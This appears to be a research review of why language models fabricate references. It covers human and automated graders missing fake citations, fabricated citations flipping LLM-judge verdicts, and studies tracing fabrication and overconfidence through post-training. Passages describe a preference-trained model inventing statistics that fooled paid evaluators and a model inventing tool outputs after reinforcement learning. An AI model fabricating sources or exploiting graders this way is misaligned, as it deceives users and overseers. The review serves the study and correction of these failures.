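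YouChat's score is some evidence against the idea that people reward any visible citation. Raters found its answers the most useful, even though its citations fully supported only 11% of its sentences, largely because many sentences had no citation. YouChat may have written better answers, but if these raters had rated answers much higher for having citations, it should have been at a disadvantage. Search Arena later found the opposite tendency in a far larger sample that covered more systems. Its result therefore deserves more weight, although it involved different people and newer chatbots.

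In the second half of the task, the workers had to open the sources, and they found that about a quarter of the citations failed to support their sentences. On 250 answers that three workers judged separately, pairs of workers agreed at least 82% of the time. The workers were not experts in the subjects of the questions, but they had passed a qualifying test and received written guidelines and personal feedback. People in this position can clearly catch unsupported citations. Their usefulness ratings didn't reflect the problem because they gave those ratings before opening the sources.

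### Three minutes and a long document

Raters under time pressure can make mistakes even when their only task is to judge accuracy. For their experiment on misleading answers, Wen and colleagues hired 35 people through the freelancing site Upwork, all native English speakers and mostly teachers, writers, editors or students. Each evaluator had three minutes to consider a model's argument about a long text and decide which of two answers was correct. Evaluators earned $3 for a correct verdict and $1.50 for a wrong one.

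The evaluators used the full three minutes on average, for answers from both before and after preference training. A text of average length (very roughly 3,750 words) would take 15 minutes to read at 250 words a minute, so they could only search for relevant passages.

Among questions that both versions of the model got wrong, the evaluators' approval of its wrong answers rose sharply after training:

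| Reward model used in training | Approved before | Approved after |
|---|---|---|
| Built on general votes from Chatbot Arena | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Built on judgments of similar question-answering arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% |

The model invented evidence both before and after training. The evidence was sometimes nonsensical or irrelevant to the answer before training, and more convincing afterwards. In one example, the trained model supported its answer to a question about open-access journals with made-up statistics, in quotations that named researchers and gave precise sums of money. An evaluator accepted the answer and explained that the "statistics indicate that the answer is correct". A fabricated reference persuades a reader in a similar way, although the experiment measured wrong answers rather than fabricated references.

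The dispute described earlier over how this model was trained matters less for what raters notice. Chandna and colleagues didn't repeat the tests with people, and evaluators with a financial incentive to be right approved about two-thirds of the model's persuasive wrong answers, however it learned to write them.

Many of the people whose votes shape models work under looser conditions than these. Wen and colleagues note that public feedback often comes from anonymous, untrained users who may spend about a minute on a comparison. Google's contractors, described earlier, also sometimes had only three minutes.

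### Which raters miss bad references

We can use the earlier formula for checking and the coefficients from the two voting sites to estimate roughly how many bad citations voters catch. Suppose an unnoticed bad citation helps an answer as much as a good one, and a voter who notices it subtracts 2 from the answer's score, as in the earlier example. The table compares two answers from equally strong models, where one answer leads by one unit in citations of the given kind.

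| | Search Arena | SciArena |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of winning with good citations | 57.1% | 53.9% |
| Chance of winning with bad citations | 56.8% | 46.2% |
| Chance of winning if the voter notices they are bad | 15.3% | 13.6% |
| Implied share of bad citations noticed | 0.7% | 19% |
| Share at which bad citations stop helping | 17% | 10% |

For Search Arena, the implied share is (57.1 − 56.8)/(57.1 − 15.3), or about 0.7%. Its voters would have to notice bad citations roughly 24 times as often before those citations stopped helping an answer. The researchers who voted in SciArena noticed about twice as many bad citations as would be needed for that to happen.

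These estimates are crude because the penalty of 2 is an assumption and the coefficients may partly reflect length or the quality of the claims. The conclusion about Search Arena is still fairly robust. Even if irrelevant citations had helped only half as much as supporting ones, the implied share would be about 8%, less than half the share needed to make them useless.

Untrained voters who judge answers on general appeal are therefore the most likely to reward bad citations. A reward model trained on their votes would learn to favour citations largely regardless of what the sources contain. Paid raters also miss bad citations when an answer is persuasive and they don't have time to read its source. Specialists do better on questions in their own fields, and ordinary paid workers do well when they are required to open each source and have time to do so.

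Hou and colleagues point out that instructions for collecting preferences often don't clearly define a good answer. They recommend clear rules for judging citations and tools that show raters the relevant passage from each source. Such tools would help most with citations whose sources don't support the claim. For a reference written from memory, someone would first have to check whether the source exists.

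## Do automated judges notice bad references?

Language models now produce much of the preference data that people once produced, and they do most rubric-based grading. These judges usually see only the question and the answers, not the cited sources.

### What the text alone gives away

A judge without a search tool can spot a bad reference by looking for parts that don't fit together, such as a citation numbered 12 in an answer with ten references, or a paper on volcanoes in a dental journal. It can also compare the reference with what it retained from training. For example, "Attention Is All You Need", a famous 2017 paper on language models, appears in most models' training data often enough for them to detect the error if an answer dates it to 1997.

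Neither method works on an internally consistent reference to an obscure paper. The details of the invented article by Schleider, Abel and Weisz fit together well, and a judge can't infer much from not remembering the article, because it doesn't remember most real articles either. The judge is also likely to have the same gaps in its knowledge as the model it grades, since both learned largely from public text. When a model judges its own output, as in DeepSeek's training, the gaps are identical. The judge is therefore least able to check the references that the model is most likely to invent.

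### Adding a fake citation to an answer

*Humans or LLMs as the Judge?* (Guiming Chen and colleagues, 2024) showed that fabricated citations can make automated judges less accurate. *Justice or Prejudice?* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2024) measured how often such a citation changes a verdict. The researchers drew 150 pairs of answers from preference datasets, had GPT-4 invent a source for one answer in each pair, and asked six models to compare the answers with and without the invented source. Verdicts sometimes change even when the answers stay the same, so the researchers also repeated comparisons without changing the answers.

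| Judge | Same verdict on a plain repeat | Same verdict after a fake citation |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 90.6% | 66.2% |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 85.6% | 84.6% |
| GPT-4o | 92.5% | 78.7% |
| GLM-4 | 88.4% | 79.6% |
| Claude 3.5 | 91.5% | 86.5% |
| Qwen2 | 90.4% | 77.9% |

Adding a fake citation to an answer made ChatGPT reverse about 24 more verdicts per hundred than repeating the same comparison did. For GPT-4-Turbo, the difference was 1 per hundred. These figures count reversals in either direction, so they don't distinguish a judge that detected the fake and marked the answer down from one that was swayed by it. In the researchers' case studies, though, judges explicitly favoured answers for having citations. Invented web addresses disrupted verdicts less than invented books or quotations did, and references written from memory usually look more like the books.

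Wang, Lou and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Judging Bias in Large Reasoning Models*, tested two models that reason before answering and three ordinary models by adding authoritative-sounding support to wrong answers. On multiple-choice questions with ten options, average accuracy fell from 61% to 47% in mathematics, 55% to 39% in chemistry, 68% to 51% in history and 77% to 66% in psychology. On four sets of human preferences, where the judge compared two answers, average accuracy changed by between −1 and +8 percentage points.

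The judges averaged 66% on that set without the added authority and 74% with it. Wang and colleagues suggest that an expert citation sometimes prompts a judge to check an answer more carefully. The 8-point gain may just be noise, though, because the judges averaged 73% on unaltered answers from the same set in another experiment in the paper. The losses on factual questions are too large to explain this way, because the baselines for those subjects differed by at most 5 points between the two experiments.

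Reasoning did not reliably protect the judges. Across the four factual subjects, DeepSeek-R1 lost about 11 points on average, half as much as DeepSeek-V3, a non-reasoning model from the same family. But a reasoning model based on Llama 3.3 lost about 20 points, compared with 14 for Llama 3.3 itself.

### Warning the judge

In *The Judge Can Debias Itself*, Yin, Wu and colleagues (2026) ran a harsher test on newer models. They took 500 questions from TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods. Another model added fabricated citations, names of institutions and scholarly jargon to each wrong answer, and kept the right answer plain. The judge then had to pick the right answer. In a second condition, the prompt included a warning about false authority. In a third, the judge reviewed its first verdict for bias and decided again.

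| Judge | No warning | Warning | Review of first verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.8% | 90.6% | 84.4% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 71.2% | 82.8% | 82.4% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 51.0% | 74.8% | 65.6% |

Random guessing would score 50%, so Gemma did no better than chance without a warning. Yin and colleagues give no scores for the unaltered answers, but another of their tests allows a rough comparison. When wrong answers to TruthfulQA questions sounded confident and right answers sounded hesitant, the three judges still scored 99.0%, 92.4% and 92.8%. They could evidently tell right from wrong on most such questions, so the fake citations and jargon probably account for most of the errors they made when these were added.

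Without a warning, Claude got 106 questions wrong. Having it review its verdicts fixed 28 of these errors, while the warning fixed 62. When a review failed, Claude typically recognised that the citation was fabricated and the claim false, but still called its verdict in favour of the answer unbiased because the answer was relevant to the question.

A warning is easy to add, but this test can't show that it helps judges tell fabricated references from real ones. Only the wrong answers had citations, and all the citations were fake, so a judge that always picked the answer without citations would score 100%. Training a model with that judge would teach the model to stop citing.

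A better design would pair each of the true and false claims with both real and fabricated citations. Khurana, RN and Kumar (2026), in *Authority, Truth, and Citation Bias*, built such a test, though not for models that compare answers. Across seven models, adding either a real or a fabricated citation consistently raised hallucination rates.

### What judges reward in ordinary answers

Hou and colleagues gave four open models the same pairs of answers that researchers had voted on at SciArena. Each model judged every pair twice, once in each order. The prompt asked for "appropriate use of citations" but didn't include the sources. Skywork is a reward model trained to compare answers, while the other three are general-purpose models. The table shows how many percentage points an answer's chance of winning changes when its lead in each feature rises by one standard deviation. A dash marks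 effects that were not significant.

| Feature | Researchers | Llama | Gemma | Qwen | Skywork |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diversity of sources | +1.8 | +7.5 | +5.2 | +6.2 | +7.0 |
| Number of citations | −3.5 | −2.1 | – | – | −12.8 |
| Length | – | +10.1 | +11.1 | +9.4 | – |
| Content the other answer lacks | +4.2 | +11.3 | +13.5 | +18.0 | +9.2 |

All four judges favoured diverse sources about three to four times as strongly as the researchers did. An invented source raises the diversity score as much as a real one. If an answer cites four papers once each, citing a fifth once raises the score from 2 to 2.32. The judges' preferences are correlations, so diversity may partly stand in for other qualities, but a reward model could still learn to reward it.

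The general-purpose judges also favoured longer answers, and instructions not to do so made little difference. When Hou and colleagues told judges to ignore length, 97% to 99% of the verdicts stayed the same. Yin and colleagues found that a warning about length changed accuracy by about one point at most. Warnings therefore seem to work better for false authority than for length.

Unlike the human annotators on ResearchQA, the judges didn't reliably penalise mismatches between citations and the reference list (their estimated responses ranged from −2.3 to +1.2 points). Lack of access to the sources can't explain this, because the mismatches are visible in the answer.

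### Wrong years, scrambled titles and swapped links

Hou and colleagues also altered reference lists directly. In each of the 169 ResearchQA pairs, they picked one answer at random, left its text alone and changed its reference list in one of four ways:

- They replaced every year with a future one.
- They replaced every year with a wrong past one.
- They shuffled the words in each title.
- They swapped the links between references, so that titles no longer matched their links.

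Changing years and titles lowered every judge's preference for the altered answer, by 5.9 to 20.1 percentage points. Swapping the links lowered it by only 2.0 to 4.0 points, and the effect was significant for just two judges.

The judges therefore respond to the contents of a reference list, but perhaps only to how odd they look. A title with its words in random order looks wrong even to someone who has never heard of the paper, while a fabricated title usually reads normally. Swapped links are a serious fault for a reader who wants to open the sources, but they are hard to see in the text, and the judges penalize them least.

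The results for years also suggest that the judges don't track validity. Every judge deducted more for wrong past years than for future years, by 2.7 to 9.2 points, even though a wrong past year may be a small error in a reference to a real paper and a future publication year is impossible.

Perhaps the judges didn't have the current date, or they favoured references that looked recent. *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026) found that judges favoured answers labelled as coming from 2025 and rarely mentioned the date when explaining their verdicts.

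 Hou and colleagues found no significant preference for newer citations on SciArena, however, which counts against the second explanation.

Some of the penalty may still reflect real knowledge, since a judge that has learned when a well-known paper came out could detect a wrong year. Researchers could test this by replacing real references with equally tidy invented ones and checking whether the judges' preference falls. They should also test replacing just one reference, because a single fabrication among ten real references is much harder to detect than a list in which every year is wrong.

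### When the judge can search

Findeis, Weers and colleagues (2025), in *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?*, built a judge that splits each answer into separate facts, looks them up on the web and then compares the answers. To test it, they generated pairs of long factual answers and inserted errors into one answer in each pair. With a simple prompt, GPT-4o picked the better answer 63% of the time without search and 81% with it. When a longer prompt instructed GPT-4o to write its own answer first, it picked the better answer 78% of the time without search and 80% with it. When human annotators expressed a preference, they were correct about 77% of the time.

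A better prompt therefore helped almost as much as search did. This probably won't hold for obscure references, because a judge can't find out whether a paper exists by writing its own answer. The search tool also checked claims rather than references, so an invented paper attached to a true claim could pass.

Checking the references themselves takes more than a database lookup. Naboulsi found that lookup alone agreed with human labels on only 46% of a hand-checked sample, partly because it couldn't distinguish nonexistent works from those missing from its databases. A model with web search then rechecked the 31,980 citations that the lookup had labeled fabricated or unverifiable. If the model's check was inconclusive, the lookup's label stayed, so some real but hard-to-find works may still have counted as fabricated.

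Automated judges can do well on legal citations. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) used a judge with a rubric to classify 5,140 citations to numbered legal norms. The judge found that 45.2% pointed to the wrong norm and 1.6% to one that doesn't exist. On a sample checked by three legal reviewers, the judge agreed with them in 91% of cases about whether a citation was wrong or invented. All the disagreements were bad citations that the judge missed.

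Search still requires judgment. *DeepFact* (2026) describes a checking agent that searches the literature but sometimes misses important evidence, or finds a closely matching source and misreads it.

### How benchmarks for research reports grade citations

Deep research agents search the web in many steps and write long reports with citations. *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (Hwang, Naik and colleagues, 2026) reviews 17 benchmarks for these agents and compares 12 in detail. Ten of the 12 measure citation precision (the share of citations that support their claims), citation recall (the share of claims that their citations support), or both.

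Many benchmarks score citations separately from quality. *DeepResearch Bench* (Du, Xu and colleagues, 2025) used one judge to grade reports on coverage, depth, readability and how well they followed instructions, after removing the citation formatting. A second judge checked each claim against the text of the cited page. In a check of 100 claims, the second judge agreed with people on 96% of the supported ones and 92% of the unsupported ones.

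A report can therefore score well on quality despite many invented links. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, tested links from ten systems on this benchmark and counted a link as hallucinated if it didn't work and the Wayback Machine, an archive of web pages, had no record of it. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Research had the highest quality score in Du and colleagues' results, 48.9, but also the highest share of hallucinated links, 13.3%, or about 15 per report. OpenAI's agent scored almost as well on quality, 47.0, and only 3.5% of its links were hallucinated. These results fit better with graders failing to penalize fabrication than with graders rewarding it.

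ScholarQA-CS2, a benchmark that Hwang and colleagues examined, comes closer to rewarding fabricated references. It normally requires excerpts from the cited sources, but the judge can award half credit if only a title is available. The overall score averages four measures, two of which concern citations, so a list of plausible titles could earn up to 0.25 out of 1 even if the judge never saw a source. An answer that admitted to having no sources would presumably earn nothing on those two measures.

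Other benchmarks are stricter. *Understanding DeepResearch via Reports* (2025) gives a citation 1 point for full support, 0 for partial support and −1 for none, then averages the scores, so a report scores higher if it leaves a bad citation out. *CompareDR* (2026) judges each citation only on the text of the cited source, and other sources can't make up for a bad one. Its category for insufficient material could cover both an invented source and a real one that the grader can't open.

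A check for whether a link exists would be easy to add. Rao and colleagues' tool for this is 83 lines of Python. It couldn't classify 10% to 20% of links, often because websites blocked automated visits, and it can't check a reference that has no link.

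## Does post-training raise fabrication, and at which stage?

Graders who overlook fabricated references can't discourage them, but training with such graders doesn't necessarily make models fabricate more. Researchers can test whether it does by asking the same questions of copies of a model saved before and after each training stage. Naboulsi did this for references in a study published in November 2026. Naboulsi had registered the hypotheses and statistical tests in May, before any model had answered a question.

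### Nine hundred questions and four prompts

The questions cover US federal case law, medicine and a broad mix of academic subjects. Each field has 300 questions, divided equally into three groups:

- **Well-known works**, such as academic papers with at least 1,000 citations.
- **Obscure works**, which exist but have only 2 to 49 citations.
- **Unanswerable questions**, which ask about works that don't exist. Naboulsi searched four databases for each invented work and dropped it if anything similar turned up.

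The questions about obscure works were meant to distinguish fabrication caused by training incentives from fabrication caused by an inability to recall references. A model that fabricates only because it can't recall a reference should behave much the same on obscure and unanswerable questions, since it can't give a correct reference for either. Naboulsi argued that a model trained towards fabrication should behave differently on the two groups, because the honest answer differs between them, and predicted that post-training would raise fabrication most on obscure works.

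The models came from three open families, Tülu 3 with 8 billion parameters, Tülu 3 with 70 billion and OLMo 2 with 13 billion. Each family had four checkpoints, or saved copies: the base model, the model after supervised fine-tuning, the model after preference training (by direct preference optimisation) and the final release. For Tülu 3, the final release had also gone through reinforcement learning.

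Each checkpoint answered every question four times, each time with a different prompt. The first prompt was the question alone. The second asked for at least two academic citations with authors, year, title and venue or DOI. The third asked for at least three substantial paragraphs, and the prompt didn't mention sources. The fourth told the model to say so if it wasn't certain that a source existed. Software and a model with web search checked the 40,840 citations in the 43,200 answers. An answer with even one fabricated reference counted as a fabrication, and an answer with no references counted as honest.

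### Fabrication by training stage

Fabrication rose steeply in all three model families. For obscure works, the estimated share of answers with a fabricated reference went from 4.8% in base models to 56.7% in the final ones.

Most of the rise came early. Compared with base models, the odds of fabrication were 10 times as high after supervised fine-tuning and 17 times as high after preference training, and they stayed at 17 in the final models. (Odds are p/(1 − p), so a model that starts at 5% would reach about 34% if its odds rose tenfold and 47% if they rose seventeenfold.)

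The table combines the results for all questions and prompts. The last row for each family is a rough calculation that divides the share of answers with a fabricated reference by the share with any citation.

| Family | Share of answers | Base | Supervised fine-tuning | Preference training | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B | Any citation | 21% | 62% | 80% | 80% |
| | Fabricated reference | 9% | 36% | 51% | 53% |
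| | Fabricated, if the answer cites anything | 44% | 58% | 64% | 66% |
| Tülu 3 70B | Any citation | 19% | 67% | 84% | 84% |
| | Fabricated reference | 9% | 29% | 41% | 41% |
| | Fabricated, if the answer cites anything | 48% | 43% | 48% | 48% |
| OLMo 2 13B | Any citation | 5% | 55% | 76% | 76% |
| | Fabricated reference | 3% | 34% | 49% | 49% |
| | Fabricated, if the answer cites anything | 62% | 62% | 65% | 64% |

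Naboulsi reasonably concludes that the later stages don't account for most of the rise in fabrication, but preference training still added 12 to 16 percentage points in every family, more than a third of the total rise.

Post-training seems to have raised fabrication in the OLMo 2 and Tülu 3 models mostly by teaching them to cite but not to cite accurately. Base models seldom fabricate references mainly because they seldom give any. When the OLMo 2 base model did cite something, its answer was about as likely to contain a fabrication as an answer from the final model. The same was true of the larger Tülu 3. Only the smaller Tülu 3 became clearly more likely to fabricate when it cited, and part of that increase could come from citing more works per answer. The comparison is rough, because the OLMo 2 base model gave only about 190 answers with citations, possibly to unusually easy or hard questions.

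### The prediction that failed

Among academic questions, the odds of fabrication rose by similar factors for well-known and obscure works. Each stage multiplied the odds by about 2.4 for well-known works. The multiplier for obscure works was 1.09 times as large (95% confidence interval 0.98 to 1.21), a difference that could easily be chance.

The original plan called for 23 checkpoints. With 12, the study had only a 73% chance of detecting an effect of the size Naboulsi had planned for. After seeing the null result and discovering the shortfall, Naboulsi added three checkpoints from the original list, under a rule that fixed in advance which ones to add and when to stop. This raised the chance of detection to 83%. The additional factor for obscure works was then 0.93, slightly in the opposite direction from the prediction.

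This is weaker evidence against the incentive explanation than it may seem. A grader who doesn't look up references gives an invented answer the same credit whether the work is obscure or nonexistent. The incentive explanation therefore predicts more fabrication on both groups than on well-known works, but gives no reason to expect a rise specific to obscure ones.

The large rise for well-known works is harder to explain. For a typical academic question, the fitted model implies these rates:

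| Question group | Base | Final |
|---|---|---|
| Well-known works | 6% | 47% |
| Obscure works | 7% | 59% |
| Unanswerable | 29% | 67% |

Fabrication shouldn't reach 47% on famous papers if it happens only when a model has no real reference to give. The study's counting method may explain part of that rate. When a model is asked for two citations, it can name the famous paper correctly and invent the second, and the study counts the whole answer as a fabrication.

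### Asking for sources

The clearest result in Naboulsi's study came from changing only the prompt. Asking for citations raised the estimated fabrication rate in post-trained models from 34% to 74%. In base models, the rate fell from 9% to 0.8%, largely because those models stopped citing.

Longer answers have room for more references, so the request for several paragraphs served as a control. Post-trained models fabricated references in 45% of their answers to it, 28 percentage points less than when asked for citations. An earlier pilot with one commercial model had found slightly more fabrication with the request for paragraphs, so Naboulsi had committed to rejecting the idea that the request for citations was responsible if a large enough reversal appeared.

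The results for base models proved less general. The base version of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B, one of the three added checkpoints, fabricated more when it was asked for citations, with its rate rising from 48% to 72%. It behaved like a post-trained model, and Naboulsi doesn't know why. Across all fifteen checkpoints, the average for base models barely changed (12% to 10%), while the average for post-trained models still rose from 35% to 75%.

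Some of the increase comes from answers containing more citations. If each citation has a 40% chance of being fabricated, an answer with one citation has a 40% chance of containing a fabrication and an answer with two has a 64% chance. Across fifteen checkpoints, asking for citations raised the odds of fabrication 6.75 times as much in post-trained models as in base models. Adjusting for the number of citations reduced that figure to 2.28. The part of the effect explained by citation count still matters, because a user who receives two invented papers is worse off than a user who receives one.

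The next table pools the twelve original checkpoints, including base models.

| Question group | Bare question | Asked for citations | Asked for a long answer | Told to admit uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well-known works | 16% | 45% | 14% | 11% |
| Obscure works | 29% | 51% | 30% | 8% |
| Unanswerable | 55% | 61% | 68% | 14% |

Asking for a long answer led to more fabrication on unanswerable questions than asking for citations did. A model asked for three paragraphs about a work that doesn't exist can write little without inventing something. So the request for citations matters most when the work is real.

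Telling models to admit uncertainty reduced fabrication in every group, and by about three-quarters on unanswerable questions. It also halved the number of citations per answer, so models may have left out some real references along with the invented ones. The instruction helped some checkpoints far more than others.

### A grader that counts citations

To find out what a careless grader would reward, Naboulsi built a simple preference model that scores an answer only on how many citations it has, whether they follow a standard format, and how plausible the author and journal names look. The model has no information about whether the cited works exist. Naboulsi trained it on Tülu 3 answers and tested it on 3,600 pairs of OLMo 2 answers, each with one from the base model and one from the final model. The preference model preferred the final model's answer in 86% of pairs.

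Almost all of that preference came from the number of citations. When the two answers had the same number, the preference fell to 52%, where 50% is chance. But 856 of those 904 pairs were ties, and the other 48 are too few to show whether plausible names and tidy formatting affect the preference model's choices.

The 86% result is weaker evidence than it looks, because the preference model learned from a mixture of base and post-trained answers rather than from raters' votes. The experiment shows that citation counts distinguish post-trained answers from base ones, and that a grader who rewarded citations would favour the model that fabricates more. It doesn't show whether real graders reward citations. Voters on Search Arena favoured answers with more citations, but the number hardly mattered to the researchers who voted on SciArena.

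### What this does to the four explanations

A capacity limit alone can't explain the results. With the same twelve models and the same unanswerable questions, the share of answers with a fabricated reference ranged from 14% to 68% depending on the prompt, and changing the prompt doesn't change what a model has stored. Capacity still affects where models fabricate, since they did so most on unanswerable questions and least on well-known works. It probably also explains why the final 70-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model fabricated in 41% of answers and the 8-billion-parameter one in 53%, because both went through the same kind of post-training.

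The compliance explanation fits best, since most of the rise came during supervised fine-tuning and requests for sources triggered fabrication. Naboulsi accepts that ordinary instruction-following could explain the results. But compliance doesn't obviously explain why fabrication rose again during preference training, unless that stage also made the models more compliant.

The strong form of the incentive explanation predicts that second rise. If graders rewarded citations without checking them, a model would cite more often but no more accurately, and that is roughly what happened in all three families. The same pattern would appear if graders preferred more detailed answers and those answers happened to contain more citations. The evidence for the weak form is better, because the rate rose every time during preference training, when it should have fallen if graders had effectively penalized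 fabricated references.

Comparing Tülu 3 before and after its final training stage helps test the scoring explanation, because that stage rewarded correct answers in mathematics and compliance with instructions that a program could check. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested Tülu 3 checkpoints on questions that a model should decline to answer, such as those with a false premise or a missing detail. Abstention mostly improved during supervised fine-tuning and preference training but got worse after the final stage. The rate of fabricated references hardly changed in that stage, going from 51% to 53% in the smaller model and staying at 41% in the larger one. The models became more willing to guess on flawed questions without inventing many more references, which is some evidence against the idea that guessing on exams carries over to reading lists. One short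 training stage can't rule that idea out, though, and benchmarks could also influence the earlier stages through the data and methods that developers choose to keep.

All of these conclusions are limited because Naboulsi compared finished checkpoints and never altered a reward. Supervised fine-tuning and preference training change many things at once, so comparing stages cannot isolate what graders rewarded. The models had 8 to 72 billion parameters, and the largest commercial systems may behave differently. One person labelled all the citations used to validate the automated checking, so the exact rates are less reliable than the large differences between them.

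### Wrong answers become more confident

Other comparisons of models before and after post-training measure confidence rather than references. In *The Alignment Paradox*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) asked five base models and their post-trained versions 22,267 factual questions. They counted confident errors, meaning wrong answers to which the model gave an average probability of at least 95% per token.

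| Model | Confident errors, base | Confident errors, post-trained | Accuracy, base | Accuracy, post-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 97 | 1,366 | 52.3% | 41.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 50 | 1,768 | 45.9% | 37.9% |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 38 | 596 | 55.3% | 45.6% |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 56 | 560 | 57.7% | 47.6% |
| Qwen3-14B | 104 | 2,061 | 51.0% | 43.4% |

Confident errors became 10 to 35 times as common, but the total number of wrong answers rose far less, so most of the change is in the models' confidence.

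The chat format accounts for part of this. Base models normally see a few sample questions and answers, while post-trained models receive the question as a chat message. Three post-trained models still made 4 to 14 times as many confident errors as their base versions when Huang and colleagues gave them the plain format. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) similarly reports that, when asked directly how confident they are, post-trained models are worse calibrated than base models whichever format they get.

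Supervised fine-tuning and preference training both seem to contribute to fabrication. In the model family built on LLaMA-3.1-8B, Huang and colleagues found that supervised fine-tuning narrowed the range of answers the model was likely to give, and preference training then widened the gap between the chosen answer and the alternatives. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) found that base models are well calibrated when they answer immediately, even with a billion parameters or fewer, and that post-training can undo this calibration.

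After post-training, a simple safeguard against fabricated references stops working. A developer could withhold any reference in which the model has low confidence, or ask several times and withhold it if the answers disagree. In the base models that Huang and colleagues tested, disagreement between repeated answers was a fairly good sign of an error, scoring 0.78 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. After post-training it scored 0.51, so a chatbot that invents a paper may invent the same one each time.

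This doesn't show why the models become more confident. Both the compliance and the incentive explanations predict it, because example answers rarely express doubt and graders may prefer answers that express none.

Post-training also leaves some weaknesses almost unchanged. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) tested how well Olmo 3 judged evidence from other sources at different stages of its training. The model's score for distinguishing coherent from incoherent descriptions of a study's methods rose from 0.44 to 0.61, but its score for distinguishing sound statistics from fabricated ones rose only from 0.02 after supervised fine-tuning to 0.06. A model with that weakness would also be a poor grader of references.

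### Experiments in which the reward is known

Reinforcement learning on automatically scored tasks allows cleaner tests, because researchers can choose the reward. Shi, Zhao and Song (2025) trained four models on about 40,000 competition maths problems for *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*. A correct answer earned 1 point, while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earned 0.

They then tested the models on questions with no answer, such as word problems with a key number missing. In one set, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct declined 30% of the unanswerable problems before training and 8% afterwards. Across three such sets, one of which was unrelated to maths, no model declined more than 16% of the questions after training.

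The scoring argument predicts this pattern, and here the researchers know what the reward was. When they replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable ones and gave the point for declining, refusals rose sharply in most of the models, so the reward affects whether a model abstains. But the experiment involved no references. A model can detect a missing number from the text of a word problem, whereas nothing in a request for papers shows which ones the model has failed to learn.

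Yin, Sha and colleagues (2025), in *The Reasoning Trap*, studied a behaviour closer to fabricating references. They asked models questions that required a software tool, such as the current time in a particular village, without providing one. An honest model would say it had no way to find out rather than invent a tool and report its output. In the GSM8K result mentioned earlier, which comes from this study, training on school maths increased such inventions.

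Their most informative experiment compared two versions of reinforcement learning with the same data and reward. In one version the model used tools directly, and in the other it first had to write out its reasoning.

| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Invents a tool when none exists | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 34.8% | 0.22 |
| Trained without written reasoning | 41.4% | 0.28 |
| Trained with written reasoning | 90.2% | 0.45 |

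Both versions were trained with the same reward, so the reward alone can't explain the difference. Yin and colleagues attribute the difference to the reasoning step. But the version with reasoning also learned the rewarded task much better, so it may have picked up more of whatever the reward encouraged.

The result also complicates the explanation that training increases fabrication by making models more compliant. After training with reasoning, the model's score on a standard instruction-following test fell slightly, from 62.4 to 59.8, while its fabrications more than doubled. But the test mostly covers simple formatting instructions, so a model could become more likely to supply whatever a user wants without scoring higher.

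Reasoning doesn't always have such a large effect. Qwen3-8B, a newer model with optional reasoning, invented tools in 5.4% of cases with reasoning and 4.1% without. Kirichenko and colleagues found that abstention was 24% lower on average in two reasoning models than in the ordinary models they were built from. The reasoning often expressed doubt that was missing from the final answer.

The experiment closest to the incentive explanation followed individual false statements through training. In *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training*, Atmakuru and Goyal (2026) trained six open models with reinforcement learning on trivia and reading-comprehension questions. The reward depended only on the final answer, so a model could write something false in its reasoning and still earn full credit. For example, it might place Mount Everest in Arizona while working out that Everest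 is the highest mountain. Between 25% and 55% of the sentences in the models' reasoning contained a false claim.

Atmakuru and Goyal extracted false statements from answers that had earned the reward and turned them into multiple-choice questions. Later checkpoints chose the false statement 4.83 percentage points more often than the model had just before that round of training. For false statements the models had made about questions left out of training, the increase was only 0.17 points. The models also became about 7% less likely to abstain when asked about a false claim that training had rewarded. It made no difference whether a model had retracted the statement in its reasoning, because the reward covered the whole output.

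Similarly, when a grader favors a good answer that contains an invented reference, training makes everything in the answer more likely, including the reference. This can happen even if the grader doesn't favor references. But if graders ignore references altogether, losing answers will contain invented ones about as often as winning answers do, and training will make those less likely. Training would then reinforce particular invented references without making the model invent more overall. The overall rate would rise only if answers with references won more often than answers without them.

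## Is the knowledge missing, or present and unused?

A capacity limit fully explains invented references only if models can't tell when they don't know the real one. If they can tell but invent a reference anyway, the problem is what training has taught them to do, and better grading could fix it.

### Fabrication by model, field and date

For *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* (2026), Topaz, Zhang and colleagues took 69 passages from published biomedical papers, removed one reference from each, and asked models from eight developers to supply the missing one without web search. They looked up every title the models gave in four indexes and counted a reference as fabricated if no paper matched.

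Of 24,518 responses, 55.4% were fabricated. The rate ranged from 10.2% for Claude Opus 4.8, which declined about half the requests, to 98.4% for Ministral 3B, a small model from Mistral. Newer models did better, but the five released in 2026 still fabricated in 35.3% of their responses.

For every developer with models of different sizes in the audit, the smallest model gave the fewest verifiable references, meaning real papers with a working identifier.

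| Developer | Smaller model | Verifiable | Larger model | Verifiable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 13.1% | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 34.6% |
| Meta | Llama 4 Scout | 2.2% | Llama 4 Maverick | 36.5% |
| Alibaba | Qwen3 8B | 0.9% | Qwen3 235B | 12.9% |

Naser (2026), in *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, checked 69,557 citations from ten commercial models. The failure rate was lowest in language processing and AI (26.6%), higher in biomedicine (39.4%) and climate science (41.8%), and highest in structural engineering (50.1%), which has a smaller presence online. Requests for recent papers failed more often (74.1%) than requests for foundational ones (55.0%), and all ten models showed this gap.

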